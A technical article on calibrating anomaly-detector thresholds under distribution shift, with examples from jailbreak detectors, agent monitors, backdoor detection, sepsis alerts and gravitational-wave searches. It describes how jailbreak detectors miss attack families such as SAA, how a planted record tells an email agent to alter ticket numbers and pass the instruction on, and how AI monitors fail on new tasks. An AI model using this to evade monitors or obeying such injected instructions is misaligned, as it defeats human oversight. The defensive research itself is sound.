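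*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general version that also allows cases to depend on one another and the population to drift during collection. For independent cases from two fixed populations, this more general limit is looser and can add almost twice the distance.

The result is not very informative at strict thresholds. For the half-standard-deviation shift, the total variation distance is 19.7%. The guarantee and the actual rate compare as follows.

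| Nominal rate | Guaranteed maximum | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24.7% | 12.6% |
| 1% | 20.7% | 3.4% |
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 0.48% |

At 0.1% the guarantee is about 40 times the actual rate. The distance reflects the event whose probability differs most between the two populations, which here is scoring above 0.25, near the middle of both distributions. About 60% of live cases score above 0.25, compared with 40% of baseline cases, but we can infer almost nothing from that difference about scores above 3.

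An operator who sets a nominal rate of 0.1% can guarantee a realised rate below 0.2% only if the distance between the two distributions is at most 0.1%. For normally distributed scores, that allows a shift in the mean of at most about 0.0025 standard deviations. Even with 320,000 cases from each population, the standard error of the difference in means would be about that large. If the shape of the distributions is unknown, estimating the distance from samples is impractical, as Correia and Louizos acknowledge.

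Still, the guarantee can't be tightened without further assumptions, because some mismatches nearly reach its limit. Suppose 98% of live traffic is exactly like the baseline, and the other 2% is a harmless new kind of request that scores above everything in the baseline data. The distance is 2%. At a nominal rate of 0.1%, the realised rate is 2.1%, or 21 times nominal, and raising the threshold within the range of the baseline scores can't bring it below 2%. At a nominal rate of 5%, the same new group would raise the realised rate only to 6.9%.

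### Tighter limits for particular mismatches

If the baseline data contain everything in the live population plus some extra material, a better limit is available. Suppose a share 1 − ε of the baseline looks like live use and the remaining ε can be anything. The baseline rate P(A) is then at least (1 − ε) × Q(A), so

realised false-alarm rate ≤ α / (1 − ε)

Barber and colleagues prove a version of this for independent cases, and recommend it for very low nominal rates, where adding a fixed amount would greatly increase the limit relative to the nominal rate. It works well for the chat and coding requests. Out of every 100 baseline requests, the five coding requests and five of the chat requests make up a 50/50 mix, and the other 90 are extra chat. So 1 − ε is 0.1, and the realised rate can be at most ten times nominal, or 9.75%. The actual rate was 5.25%. Total variation distance between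 the requests themselves would allow up to 46%, since the mixes differ by 45 percentage points. With a nominal rate of 0.1%, the multiplicative limit would be 1%, and the additive limit would still be about 45%.

However, the formula is useless for the 2% of requests that are new. No part of the baseline resembles the full live population, so ε is 1 and the limit is infinite. Barber and colleagues note that this can happen even when the total variation distance is tiny. For a strict threshold, leaving something out of the baseline matters more than including too much of something, which does limited damage.

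Comparing scores rather than raw cases also helps. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that the total variation distance between scores is never larger than the distance between cases, and may be far smaller. If every baseline prompt ended with a full stop and no live prompt did, the distance between prompts would be 1, but a detector that ignored punctuation could give both sets the same distribution of scores.

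An alarm depends only on whether the score exceeds τ, so the operator can replace total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the curves F_P and F_Q. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) finds that limits based on this distance are generally tighter, and the distance is easy to estimate from samples. But in the half-standard-deviation example the two distances are equal, and with 1,000 live scores the estimate of F_Q alone may be off by about four percentage points, which is too much for an operator with a budget of 0.1%. The main limits that Correia and Louizos propose can also be computed from samples, but they apply to the error averaged over all nominal rates from 0 to 100%, while an operator cares about one rate near the bottom of that range.

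### Where mismatches come from

Knowing why the scores differ helps an operator decide what to do about it. Most mismatches have one or more of these causes.

| Cause | A conveyor motor | Requests to an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed mix of cases | More slow running than in the baseline | More coding and less chat |
| Changed behaviour within a kind | A new lubricant alters the sound at every speed | Coding users start to paste in whole files |
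| Artefact of data collection | The engineer recorded in a quiet test hall | Curators removed typing errors and duplicates |
| Passage of time | Seasons change and parts wear | New users arrive and the software changes |

An operator who knows the false-alarm rate for each kind of case can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of changed behaviour. Let w and f be a kind's share of the baseline and its false-alarm rate there, and let w′ and f′ be the live values. Summing over kinds,

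realised − nominal = Σ (w′ − w) f + Σ w′ (f′ − f)

The first sum is the change due to the mix, and the second is the change due to behaviour within each kind of request. Suppose the live mix is 50/50 and the rate for coding requests has also risen from 10% to 14%. The overall rate is then 7.25%, up 6.275 percentage points from the original 0.975%. The mix accounts for 4.275 points and the higher rate for coding requests for the other 2.

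Whether a difference counts as a change in mix or a change within a kind depends on how finely the operator sorts the cases. If coding requests score higher because more of them contain pasted files, an operator who treats requests with and without files as separate kinds will see a change in mix. Sorting more finely is worth trying because reweighting can correct a change in mix but not a change within a kind. An increase in anomalies among the live cases doesn't count as a mismatch here, because the false-alarm rate is calculated only over normal cases.

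For security systems, Han, Wang and colleagues similarly separate changes in how often inputs occur from changes in whether a given input counts as normal in *Anomaly Detection in the Open World*. They set the first kind aside because they argue it doesn't reduce a model's performance. That seems wrong for alarm rates, since a change in mix alone multiplied false alarms by more than five in the chat and coding example. Their method avoids this problem because it compares the detector's outputs on old and new normal data, and those outputs reflect both kinds of change.

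Artefacts of collection are easy to overlook because the baseline cases may be genuine. Barber and colleagues describe forecasting an American election while counties are still reporting. A county's reporting time depends on its size and time zone, so the early results are real votes from an unrepresentative set of places. An operator who calibrates on the first thousand requests after a launch has the same problem if early users are unusual. The detector's own reference set can also create an artefact. Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on curated prompts from a collection that had also supplied some of the detector's stored harmless prompts. Prompts from that collection scored lower than real users' prompts, even though the researchers had removed exact repeats. The shared source may explain part of the difference.

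Time usually acts by changing the mix or the behaviour, but it has its own row because a threshold that was right at launch can become wrong later. Han and colleagues list new patches, devices, protocols and changes in how people use a system among the causes. Barber and colleagues simulated both abrupt and gradual change, using prediction intervals with a nominal miss rate of 10%. The average miss rate was 16.5% with two abrupt changes and 16.2% with steady drift. The miss rate jumped after each abrupt change but rose slowly under drift.

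One study used two and a half years of Australian electricity records to predict how much power passed between two states. The miss rate was 14.8%, even though the method added each new observation to its baseline. Shuffling the same records into random order, which removes any effect of time, lowered the miss rate to 10.1%. Most of the extra misses came in the middle of the period, when the transfers were noisier, and the miss rate later fell again. Someone who checked the threshold only at the beginning and the end might have concluded that it had worked throughout.

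### When the detector raises too few alarms

If live scores are lower than baseline scores, the threshold produces fewer false alarms than intended. With a mean half a standard deviation lower, nominal false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% fall to 1.6%, 0.24% and 0.017%. Barber and colleagues point out that the direction of the error can't be determined in advance without further assumptions. In prediction, for instance, errors become too frequent if the data grow noisier over time and too rare if they grow less noisy.

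When a threshold produces fewer false alarms than intended, the detector is missing anomalies that it could have caught. Suppose anomalies have a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, and the nominal false alarm rate is 1%. The detector catches 75% of anomalies under baseline conditions. If the live conditions lower both normal and anomalous scores by half a standard deviation, it catches only 57%. If they lower only the normal scores, it still catches 75%, but a threshold reset for the live population would catch 88% with a false alarm rate of 1%.

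Tehabsim and colleagues found this problem with HiddenDetect, a detector that reads a language model's internal states. On the model Mistral, a threshold set to give 5% false alarms on curated prompts flagged only 2.6% and 1.6% of harmless prompts in two collections from real users. It caught 3.7% of attacks on average, less than half the 9.4% caught with a threshold set on real users' prompts, though HiddenDetect performed poorly on Mistral with either threshold.

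People are less likely to notice this error, because reviewers complain about too many alarms but rarely about too few. The alarm count can still reveal it. A service with a million normal requests a day and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1% should produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. If only 2,400 alarms arrive, the threshold is too high for the traffic, and the operator could lower it until the count reaches the 10,000 that the reviewers planned for.

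## Testing a threshold on data like live use

An operator can catch many of these errors before launch by applying the finished threshold to normal cases that resemble live use and counting how many it flags. This tests what Tehabsim and colleagues call calibration transfer, meaning that a threshold set on one population keeps its false-alarm rate on another. The test works for any detector that produces a score, and it needs no anomalies until the last step.

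### Running the test

1. Freeze everything that affects an alarm: the detector, its reference set, the rule that turns several scores into one per alarm unit, and the threshold.
2. Collect normal cases from a source as close to live use as possible, and remove any that also appear in the reference or calibration set.
3. Apply the threshold to these cases, and also to fresh cases from the original calibration source. Report both false-alarm rates with their intervals.
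4. Set a new threshold on live-like cases, using as many as the original calibration set had. Measure its false-alarm rate on live-like cases that played no part in setting it.
5. Measure the detection rate on the same anomalies at the old threshold and the new one.

The fresh cases in step 3 are a control. If the threshold flags too many of them as well, the calibration set was probably too small or overlapped with the reference set. If it flags too many only among the live-like cases, the two sources differ. Step 4 uses equal numbers because if the new calibration set were both larger and more realistic, it would be unclear whether the size or the realism had helped.

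It is easy to make mistakes when freezing a threshold. For the AgentDojo audit, Gao recorded a digital fingerprint of the thresholds, ran the test once and kept the failed runs, but found afterwards that the saved rule flagged scores equal to the threshold. The statistical guarantee covers only a rule that flags scores above it. No test score equalled the threshold, so correcting the rule changed no decisions.

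The operator should also count alarms directly. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) studied DonkeyRail, a filter that flags an AI agent's reply if it closely resembles text the agent retrieved. The published code estimated false-alarm rates at a fixed threshold by interpolating between points on a curve. This gave a rate of 50.0% for one version of the filter, but when Xiao applied the threshold to the same data, the filter flagged 23 of 1,500 normal cases, or 1.5%. Direct counting changed the false-alarm rate for 19 of the 21 published versions.

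### How many cases the test needs

If the threshold flags k of m independent normal cases, the estimated false alarm rate is k/m. With 25 alarms in 500 cases, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%. With 5 alarms in 500, it is 1%, with an interval of about 0.4% to 2.3%, so 500 cases are too few to distinguish a detector that meets a 1% limit from one with a false alarm rate of 2%.

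To conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is below α, an operator who sees no alarms at all still needs m cases, where

(1 − α)^m ≤ 0.05

| Rate to rule out | Normal cases needed, with no alarms |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Gao uses the same formula to calculate the minimum number of calibration cases needed to certify a threshold. If even one test case raises an alarm, that minimum increases.

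These figures treat the threshold as fixed, which is right for an operator who will use that exact threshold. Someone who wants to know whether the two sources differ must also allow for luck in the calibration set. With n calibration cases, the standard error of the realised rate when the sources match is roughly

√(α(1 − α)(1/n + 1/m))

For α = 5%, n = 200 and m = 500, this is 1.8 percentage points. Tehabsim and colleagues used sets of these sizes and calculated that a matching source would give a rate above about 9% only one time in 20.

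All of this assumes independent cases. Xiao tested DonkeyRail on 192 legitimate email replies, eight from each of 24 request templates. At its default threshold, the filter flagged 70 (36.5%) of the replies written by one model. If the replies were independent, the 95% interval would be about 30% to 43%. Xiao resampled whole templates instead and got 21.9% to 51.6%. This interval is wider partly because resampling templates also varies the mix of tasks, but replies from the same template do tend to be flagged together. An operator whose test cases come from a few users or documents should resample those users or documents.

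### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim and colleagues ran the fullest version of this test, using five detectors on four chat models. They set thresholds for a nominal rate of 5% on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts from each of ToxicChat and WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts. Four of the detectors, MTK, GradSafe, HiddenDetect and a linear probe (a simple classifier), use a model's internal states or gradients. The fifth, windowed perplexity, uses only the text.

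The table shows the share of harmless ToxicChat prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

MTK's alarm rates were 2.3 to 5.4 times the nominal 5%, although its rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5% on fresh Dolly prompts. Of the 20 combinations of detector and model, 19 exceeded 5% and 16 exceeded 9%, the highest rate that chance might explain. On WildChat, 19 of 20 again exceeded 5%. The exception both times was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which raised too few alarms, as described earlier.

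The researchers also checked other explanations. They calibrated MTK on equally small samples of ToxicChat to see whether 200 calibration prompts were too few, and its false-alarm rate was lower than with Dolly. They also checked whether the "harmless" WildChat prompts included attacks, but removing those with obvious signs of a jailbreak made little difference. Some attacks may remain because WildChat's labels were generated automatically. But MTK flagged 20.0% of the WildChat prompts on Llama-2. For the true false-alarm rate to be 5%, nearly 16% of those prompts would have to be hidden attacks, all of them flagged.

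MTK's stored prompts and calibration prompts overlap in their sources, and the linear probe has the same overlap. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because windowed perplexity has no reference examples and its rates were still between 12.2% and 17.4%.

Thresholds set on one real-user collection worked better on the other than thresholds set on Dolly did, though not perfectly. This suggests that even an imperfect substitute for live traffic is worth using. The experiment can't show which difference between curated and real prompts raised the scores, because it changed them all together, including differences such as topic, length and tidiness. ToxicChat and WildChat are also only stand-ins for live traffic, and a company whose users mostly ask about tax returns might get quite different rates.

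### What recalibration does to detection

When Tehabsim and colleagues set the thresholds on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts instead, MTK's false-alarm rate on other ToxicChat prompts fell to between 3.2% and 5.4%, but detection fell too. The table gives the average share of attacks caught across twelve jailbreak families, with each threshold meant to give 5% false alarms.

| Detector | Llama-2, Dolly threshold | Llama-2, ToxicChat threshold | Llama-3, Dolly threshold | Llama-3, ToxicChat threshold |
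|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 93.3% | 74.2% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 85.6% | 64.6% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 13.1% | 8.5% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 25.2% | 28.6% | 23.3% |

One of the largest drops was for GradSafe on Mistral, from 75.4% to 35.0%.

Before recalibration, MTK caught 96.5% of attacks on Llama-2 but flagged nearly a quarter of harmless real-user prompts. An operator with a 5% limit on false alarms could not have used that threshold, so these losses should not be blamed on recalibration. An evaluation that measures false alarms on curated prompts and reports the detection rate at the same threshold will overstate what the detector can do in use.

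At a 1% false-alarm budget, with thresholds also set on ToxicChat, none of the four detectors that use model internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average, and MTK caught 12.5% on Llama-2. The measured false-alarm rates ranged from 0.4% to 2.0%, or 2 to 10 alarms in 500 prompts, so the test is too small to determine which detectors' true false-alarm rates were within the budget. Many jailbreak attempts fail on their own, so the share of attack prompts caught doesn't measure how much harm was prevented.

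### Mismatches inside one test environment

A threshold can fail on new cases from the same environment. In Xiao's experiment, an AI agent answers email after reading ten stored records. In the attacks, one record contains an instruction to add seven to a ticket number and to pass the instruction on in the reply. An attack counts as successful if each of the next two agents in the chain adds seven to a new ticket number. In the normal cases, the user asks for a plain acknowledgement, a quotation, a paraphrase or a reply that reuses a template. DonkeyRail measures how much the reply overlaps with the records, so legitimate quotation can look like an attack.

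Xiao set a separate threshold for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate replies from each. Xiao placed each threshold just above the model's fourth-highest score, which allows at most three alerts (1.6%) on those replies. Neither model's replies triggered any alerts, which can only happen if the four highest scores were tied. Each threshold was therefore just above all 192 scores. If new replies came from the same population, about one in 192 would exceed the threshold.

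The filter flagged 15 of 192 replies from Luna (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from Sol (35.9%) when both the request templates and the source formats were new. Each of the 24 templates produced eight replies from each, so Luna's 15 alerts could come from as few as two templates, and an unlucky split of templates between the two sets might explain them. Sol's 69 alerts must come from at least nine templates, which is much harder to explain by luck.

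At the higher threshold, the filter also caught only 1 of the 19 working attacks on Luna, down from 11 at the default. No attack on Sol worked, so its detection rate is undefined. Fitting the threshold to the new templates would raise it further, so the filter could still catch at most that one attack. The problem is the score itself, because overlap with the records doesn't distinguish a spreading instruction from a quotation the user asked for.

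Xiao changed the templates and the source formats together, so the experiment can't show which of them raised the scores. In an earlier run where the calibration and test replies shared templates, the calibrated threshold gave no false alerts on the test replies, but the normal cases in that run also differed in other ways. The rates also depend on Xiao's decision to make half of the normal cases quotation or template reuse. Ordinary email probably contains much less of either, and at the default threshold the filter flagged none of the plain acknowledgements.

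Gao's AgentDojo audit is more worrying, because the calibration procedure was stricter. Gao had 100 calibration cases with safe attempts. When m scores are drawn independently from a population, the share of the population that scores above the r-th highest follows a Beta(r, m − r + 1) distribution. Gao sets the threshold at the r-th highest calibration score, using the largest r for which the 95% upper limit of that distribution is within the false-alarm budget. For a 10% budget, this was the fifth-highest score, with an upper limit of 8.9%. On 75 new cases, that threshold should typically raise about four false alarms. Two monitors raised 15 each and a third raised 14, which are the 20.0% and 18.7% rates reported earlier.

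Gao's figure of "less than 0.2%" assumes that the 75 cases are independent. If several of them share a user task, the true probability is higher, though a mismatch is still the more likely explanation. The agent, code and thresholds were the same in both sets, but the user tasks differed. The 75 cases are spread over four groups of tasks, which leaves too few in each to identify which tasks are responsible.

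It also had too few positive cases. Before the test began, Gao had set a minimum of 40 cases with an unsafe attempt, but got 38. Gao therefore labelled the evidence insufficient and did not add more cases. The shortfall mainly affects the detection rates. A monitor that caught 22 of the 38 has a detection rate of 58%, with a 95% interval from about 42% to 72%. The shortfall doesn't affect the count of false alarms, which depends on the 75 cases with safe attempts.

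The same procedure gave better results on other benchmarks. With an allowed false-alarm rate of 10%, monitors that read a model's activations had false-alarm rates of 2.0% on a benchmark of high-stakes requests and 8.7% on one about predicting refusals. A different activation monitor raised no false alarms on AgentDojo at the same setting, but it caught only 4 of the 38 positive cases. The procedure set no threshold on the benchmark with just 23 calibration cases, so there were no false alarms, and Gao rightly does not count this as a success.

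### When anomalies still stand out

A threshold can stop working even though the detector still ranks anomalies above normal cases. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and activates with a secret trigger. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens (pieces of words), which the large model then accepts or rejects. When a trigger fires, the large model begins the attacker's response, the small one doesn't predict it, and the share of accepted tokens drops, in one test from around 0.65 to 0.11. SpecGuard flags answers with an unusually low acceptance rate.

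Wen and colleagues measured the acceptance rate on four kinds of harmless request. It averaged about 0.68 for summaries of news articles and 0.83 for school mathematics problems, where the next token is easier to guess. The AUROC for separating triggered from clean requests was 0.979 for chat, 1.000 for mathematics, 0.965 for code and 0.874 for summaries. It was still 0.969 when they pooled the four kinds and used one score for all of them, even though an acceptance rate that is normal for summaries is low for mathematics.

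The false-alarm rate depends on the spread of acceptance rates as well as their averages. Suppose acceptance rates were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.10 for both mathematics and summaries. A threshold of 0.67 would then flag 5% of clean mathematics answers but about 44% of clean summaries. A triggered answer at 0.11 would be far below either group, so an operator could lower the threshold for summaries a long way and still catch it.

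Most of SpecGuard's false alarms come from very short answers, in which a few unpredictable tokens determine the score. Among the 5% of clean answers with the lowest acceptance rates, the median length was 2 tokens, compared with 113 overall. If one kind of request tends to get shorter answers, the effect of length would look like an effect of text type. Comparing answers of similar length across the four kinds of request would help separate the two effects.

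The same thing happens when a system changes over time. Islam and Miranskyy (2026), in *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets*, tested detectors on measurements from computer systems, such as processor load and response times. They used the first 70% of each record to train the detectors and choose the threshold, then ran each detector once on the last 30%. They report a benchmark score that is 100 for an ideal detector, 0 for one that never raises an alarm, and negative when the penalty for false alarms outweighs the credit for detections.

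None of the 45 scores on Microsoft's records from live services was negative, but 17 of the 50 were on Exathlon, a set of simulated workloads with 2,283 measurements at each moment. To find out why, the researchers compared two Exathlon applications, calculating how far each moment's measurements were from the average of the training period. In the first application, normal moments were about as far from that average in the later period as before, and one of the neural-network detectors scored 62. In the second, normal moments drifted steadily away from the average, and the same kind of detector scored −7,929. In one recording from the second application, the detector's alarms overlapped with real faults, but false alarms still brought its score down to −159.

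Isolation Forest, a simpler detector that doesn't reconstruct the measurements, scored 47 on the application that drifted. It raised few alarms during the shifted period, so it avoided the penalty. But raising few alarms counted against it on the stable application, where it scored 0 and every neural network scored at least 48.

These scores combine false alarms with missed faults, so they aren't realised false-alarm rates, and they become very negative when a record has few faults and long normal periods. Islam and Miranskyy also chose thresholds to maximise the benchmark score on a slice of the training period, not to meet a nominal rate. A threshold from the earlier period failed later, but the split by date can't separate the effect of time passing from that of a change in the computers' workload.

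### Sepsis alerts in hospitals

Hospital sepsis alerts are a rare example of a fixed threshold in use while the population changed. The Epic Sepsis Model scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, a few weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at a threshold score of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The table shows daily figures for selected weeks, numbered from each health system's first COVID-19 case.

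| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first and fifth rows, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which kept healthier patients away, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. This can explain only part of the rise in the alert rate. Even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the earlier 953 alerts a day among the remaining 6,634 patients would give a rate of 14%, not the observed 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who scored higher than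 the earlier ones.

Wong and colleagues didn't assess the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether the extra alerts were false alarms or correct alerts about sicker people. Staff had to deal with them either way. But an operator who saw only this table would need to check a sample of the alerts to know whether to raise the threshold or hire more nurses.

Some of the same researchers later tested the model's second version, which each health system had tuned on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. They chose a separate threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. The table shows the false-alarm rate at that threshold, counted once per visit and once per score. (The rate per score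 counts an alarm as false if sepsis didn't follow within four hours.)

| Health system | Threshold | False-alarm rate per visit | False-alarm rate per score | Median scores per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 4% | 93 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 7% | 83 |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 3% | 16 |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 4% | 11 |

A threshold borrowed from another hospital could work badly. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases, and a threshold of 37 would have missed more of them. At Emory, a threshold of 14 would have raised more false alarms than 37 did. The tuning in effect gave each health system its own model, so a score of 30 may not mean the same thing at any two of them. The study therefore can't separate differences between patients from differences in tuning or record-keeping.

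The last two columns suggest another cause. Michigan and MetroHealth had the same false-alarm rate per score, but a typical visit at Michigan produced about eight times as many scores, so it had many more chances to trigger a false alarm. Testing scores individually would have shown no difference between the two, even though staff at Michigan would have seen false alarms on about four times the share of visits. The researchers advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients before relying on it.

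## Collecting the baseline data

A hospital that tests a sepsis model on its own patients can use years of existing records. But most operators have to assemble their baseline data deliberately, deciding where the cases will come from, which kinds to include, how to keep anomalies out and how many to collect.

The false-alarm guarantee requires calibration cases to be exchangeable with live ones. An unrepresentative reference set, if fixed beforehand, affects only how well the detector finds anomalies. An operator with only a few hundred live cases should therefore usually calibrate on them and build the reference set from data that are easier to collect.

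### Live traffic, public logs and synthetic cases

A random sample of live traffic is the closest match, since it comes from the right users, software and season. The operator should sample whole alarm units, such as tasks, and spread the sample over many days and users. If an older filter already blocks some requests and the new detector will run in front of it, the detector will receive requests that are missing from any log made behind the filter.

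A service that hasn't launched has no traffic to sample. The operator can start with substitute data, run the detector without raising alerts for the first few weeks after launch, and then reset the threshold from the recorded scores. But live data may contain personal information, which limits who can read them, and may include anomalies the detector is meant to find.

Public logs of real users are a reasonable substitute. In the jailbreak tests described earlier, a threshold set on one such log held up better on another log than a threshold set on curated prompts did. But a log reflects only one service's users at the time it was recorded. Public logs also pose a risk for detectors that use a model's internal computation, because a model trained on those logs may process them differently from new cases.

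Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoided that risk by taking their reference images from the test portion of each data set, which the models had not trained on. Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging cases where a model reaches its output through unusual internal computation, even if the output looks fine. In one experiment on detecting images that contain a backdoor trigger, the researchers added random noise to the reference images only, to imitate careless data collection. With a little noise, all three versions of their detector kept an AUROC above 0.96. When the researchers doubled the noise, the version that compares an image with each class of reference images separately and keeps the best match fell from 0.985 to 0.717, while the version that averages over the whole reference set stayed at about 0.99. The harm from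 a flaw in the reference data can therefore depend on how the detector uses them.

People write synthetic cases by hand or generate them from templates or with a language model. The operator knows these cases are harmless and can produce kinds that are rare in live traffic, such as requests in an uncommon language. But they lack variety. Five thousand prompts from 20 templates may be little more varied than 20 prompts, and they will lack the typing errors and pasted files of real users unless someone adds them. AI developers can also replay recorded conversations through a new model, which keeps the users' side genuine. Synthetic cases are more useful for filling gaps in the reference set than for calibration, where their proportions would have to match live use.

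### Building a background by breaking true pairs

Gravitational-wave astronomers can't collect clean baseline data. Nothing blocks gravitational waves, so they can never shield a detector to record its noise alone. They solve this by using two detectors. The two LIGO observatories in the United States are about 3,000 kilometres apart, and a gravitational wave travels at the speed of light, so a real signal reaches both within about 10 milliseconds. Noise can also produce a blip in both records at nearly the same moment, and the astronomers need to know how often that happens by chance.

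To estimate how often coincidences happen by accident, the astronomers shift one detector's record in time by much more than 10 milliseconds, say five seconds, and search the pair again. A real signal no longer lines up with itself, so nearly every coincidence in the shifted records is an accident. The records still contain real detector noise, including odd blips that nobody could have simulated. Repeating the search with 1,000 different shifts of ten days of records gives the equivalent of 10,000 days of background, enough to estimate the frequency of accidents that occur once in several years.

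All the shifts reuse the same ten days, so a rare kind of blip that didn't occur in those days won't appear in any of them. Shifting also misaligns noise that hits both detectors at once, such as a magnetic disturbance, just as it does a signal, so the shifted records understate this noise. A loud real signal remains in each detector's record, where it can line up by chance with noise in the other and make the background look worse than it is.

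Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, applies a similar idea to photographs of manufactured parts. An image detector can point to the spot that looks most abnormal, and researchers often check whether this spot overlaps the region where a person marked the defect. But if both the defects and the detector's spots tend to be near the centre, many overlaps are coincidences. Deng therefore compared each photograph's spot with the regions marked on other photographs. With one imaging method, a detector raised an alarm and overlapped the correct region on 68.7% of defective parts. The figure was 68.0% with regions from other photographs, so almost all of the apparent accuracy could be explained by where defects usually are. With a different imaging method, the same detector scored 38.2% with the correct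 regions and 12.3% with regions from other photographs, which is much better evidence that it was finding the defects.

The choice of new pairs also affects the baseline. On photographs of magnetic tiles, one detector overlapped the correct region on 26.0% of defective tiles. The rate was 5.8% when each tile was paired with the region from any other defective tile, and 7.5% when the region came from a tile with the same type of defect. The second comparison is stricter because defects of one type probably resemble each other in shape and position.

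Breaking pairs works only when a link between the two records makes a case anomalous and normal cases have no such link. The DonkeyRail filter, for instance, flags an agent's reply if it overlaps with text the agent retrieved. Pairing each reply with text from a different task would remove the attacks that copy themselves into replies, but it would also remove the legitimate quotations that cause false alarms, so a threshold set on those pairs would be far too low.

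### What to put in the reference set

MTK, the jailbreak detector with 1,600 stored prompts, is a good example of how much the contents of a reference set can matter. At each layer of the language model, MTK ranks the stored prompts by their distance from the new prompt and calculates the average rank of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (m₁ + … + m_k)/k

Here m_j is the number of malicious stored prompts closer than the j-th nearest harmless one. Suppose k is 3 and the four nearest prompts are harmless, harmless, malicious and harmless. The harmless ones have ranks 1, 2 and 4, so r is 2.33. The Isolation Forest algorithm then gives a high score to prompts whose r values across the layers are unusual for a harmless prompt.

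The score therefore measures how unusual a prompt is, which may have little to do with how malicious it is. Tehabsim and colleagues found an example in SAA, a family of jailbreaks that puts a harmful request in a template and adds a string chosen to overcome the model's refusal. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer malicious near neighbours than ordinary harmless prompts did.

The researchers then changed the reference set by replacing 200 of its 800 malicious stored prompts. All 200 came from the PKU-SafeRLHF data set, which had supplied 600 of the 800. In the control condition, the replacements were other prompts from the same data set. In the main condition, they were prompts shaped like SAA attacks, none of which appeared in the test. Two further conditions used shuffled and random variants of the SAA-shaped prompts. Each time, the researchers refitted the Isolation Forest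 and reset the threshold for 5% false alarms. The table gives the share of SAA attacks caught, followed by the average share caught across the other eleven families.

| Replacement prompts | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% / 61.0% | 0.2% / 78.5% | 43.8% / 47.2% | 1.1% / 56.3% |
| Ordinary | 0.0% / 55.5% | 0.2% / 78.9% | 35.7% / 41.7% | 0.9% / 55.9% |
| SAA-shaped | 70.6% / 56.4% | 100% / 72.7% | 32.4% / 9.5% | 100% / 49.2% |
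| SAA-shaped, shuffled | 67.0% / 57.0% | 100% / 72.8% | 33.9% / 12.0% | 100% / 44.7% |
| SAA-shaped, random | 37.6% / 58.6% | 100% / 76.2% | 0.0% / 13.8% | 100% / 42.1% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, SAA-shaped prompts raised detection of SAA from about 1% or less to 100%. Ordinary replacements barely changed SAA detection on these models, so the increase came from the kind of prompt added. However, detection of the other families fell by between 2 and 14 percentage points. On Mistral, the same change did not improve detection of SAA and cut average detection of the other families from 47.2% to between 9.5% and 13.8%.

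Storing examples of a known attack turns the anomaly detector partly into a signature detector. That may be worthwhile when the attack is already in circulation, but the operator has to measure detection of every other attack family again after each addition. Each result in the table is an average over only three reference sets for one detector, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other reference sets or detectors.

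A few bad entries can also affect the scores. In MTK's released configuration for Llama-2, the 1,600 reference entries included three formatting artefacts from the PKU-SafeRLHF data, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random draws of the configuration, the AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when the reference set contained more of these artefacts (a rank correlation of 0.83). Replacing the artefacts with normal malicious prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing normal prompts had much less effect. The three artefacts had therefore made MTK look better at ranking SAA attacks. They mainly affected the ranking and didn't explain why MTK missed SAA at the 5% threshold, and the researchers demonstrated the effect only on Llama-2.

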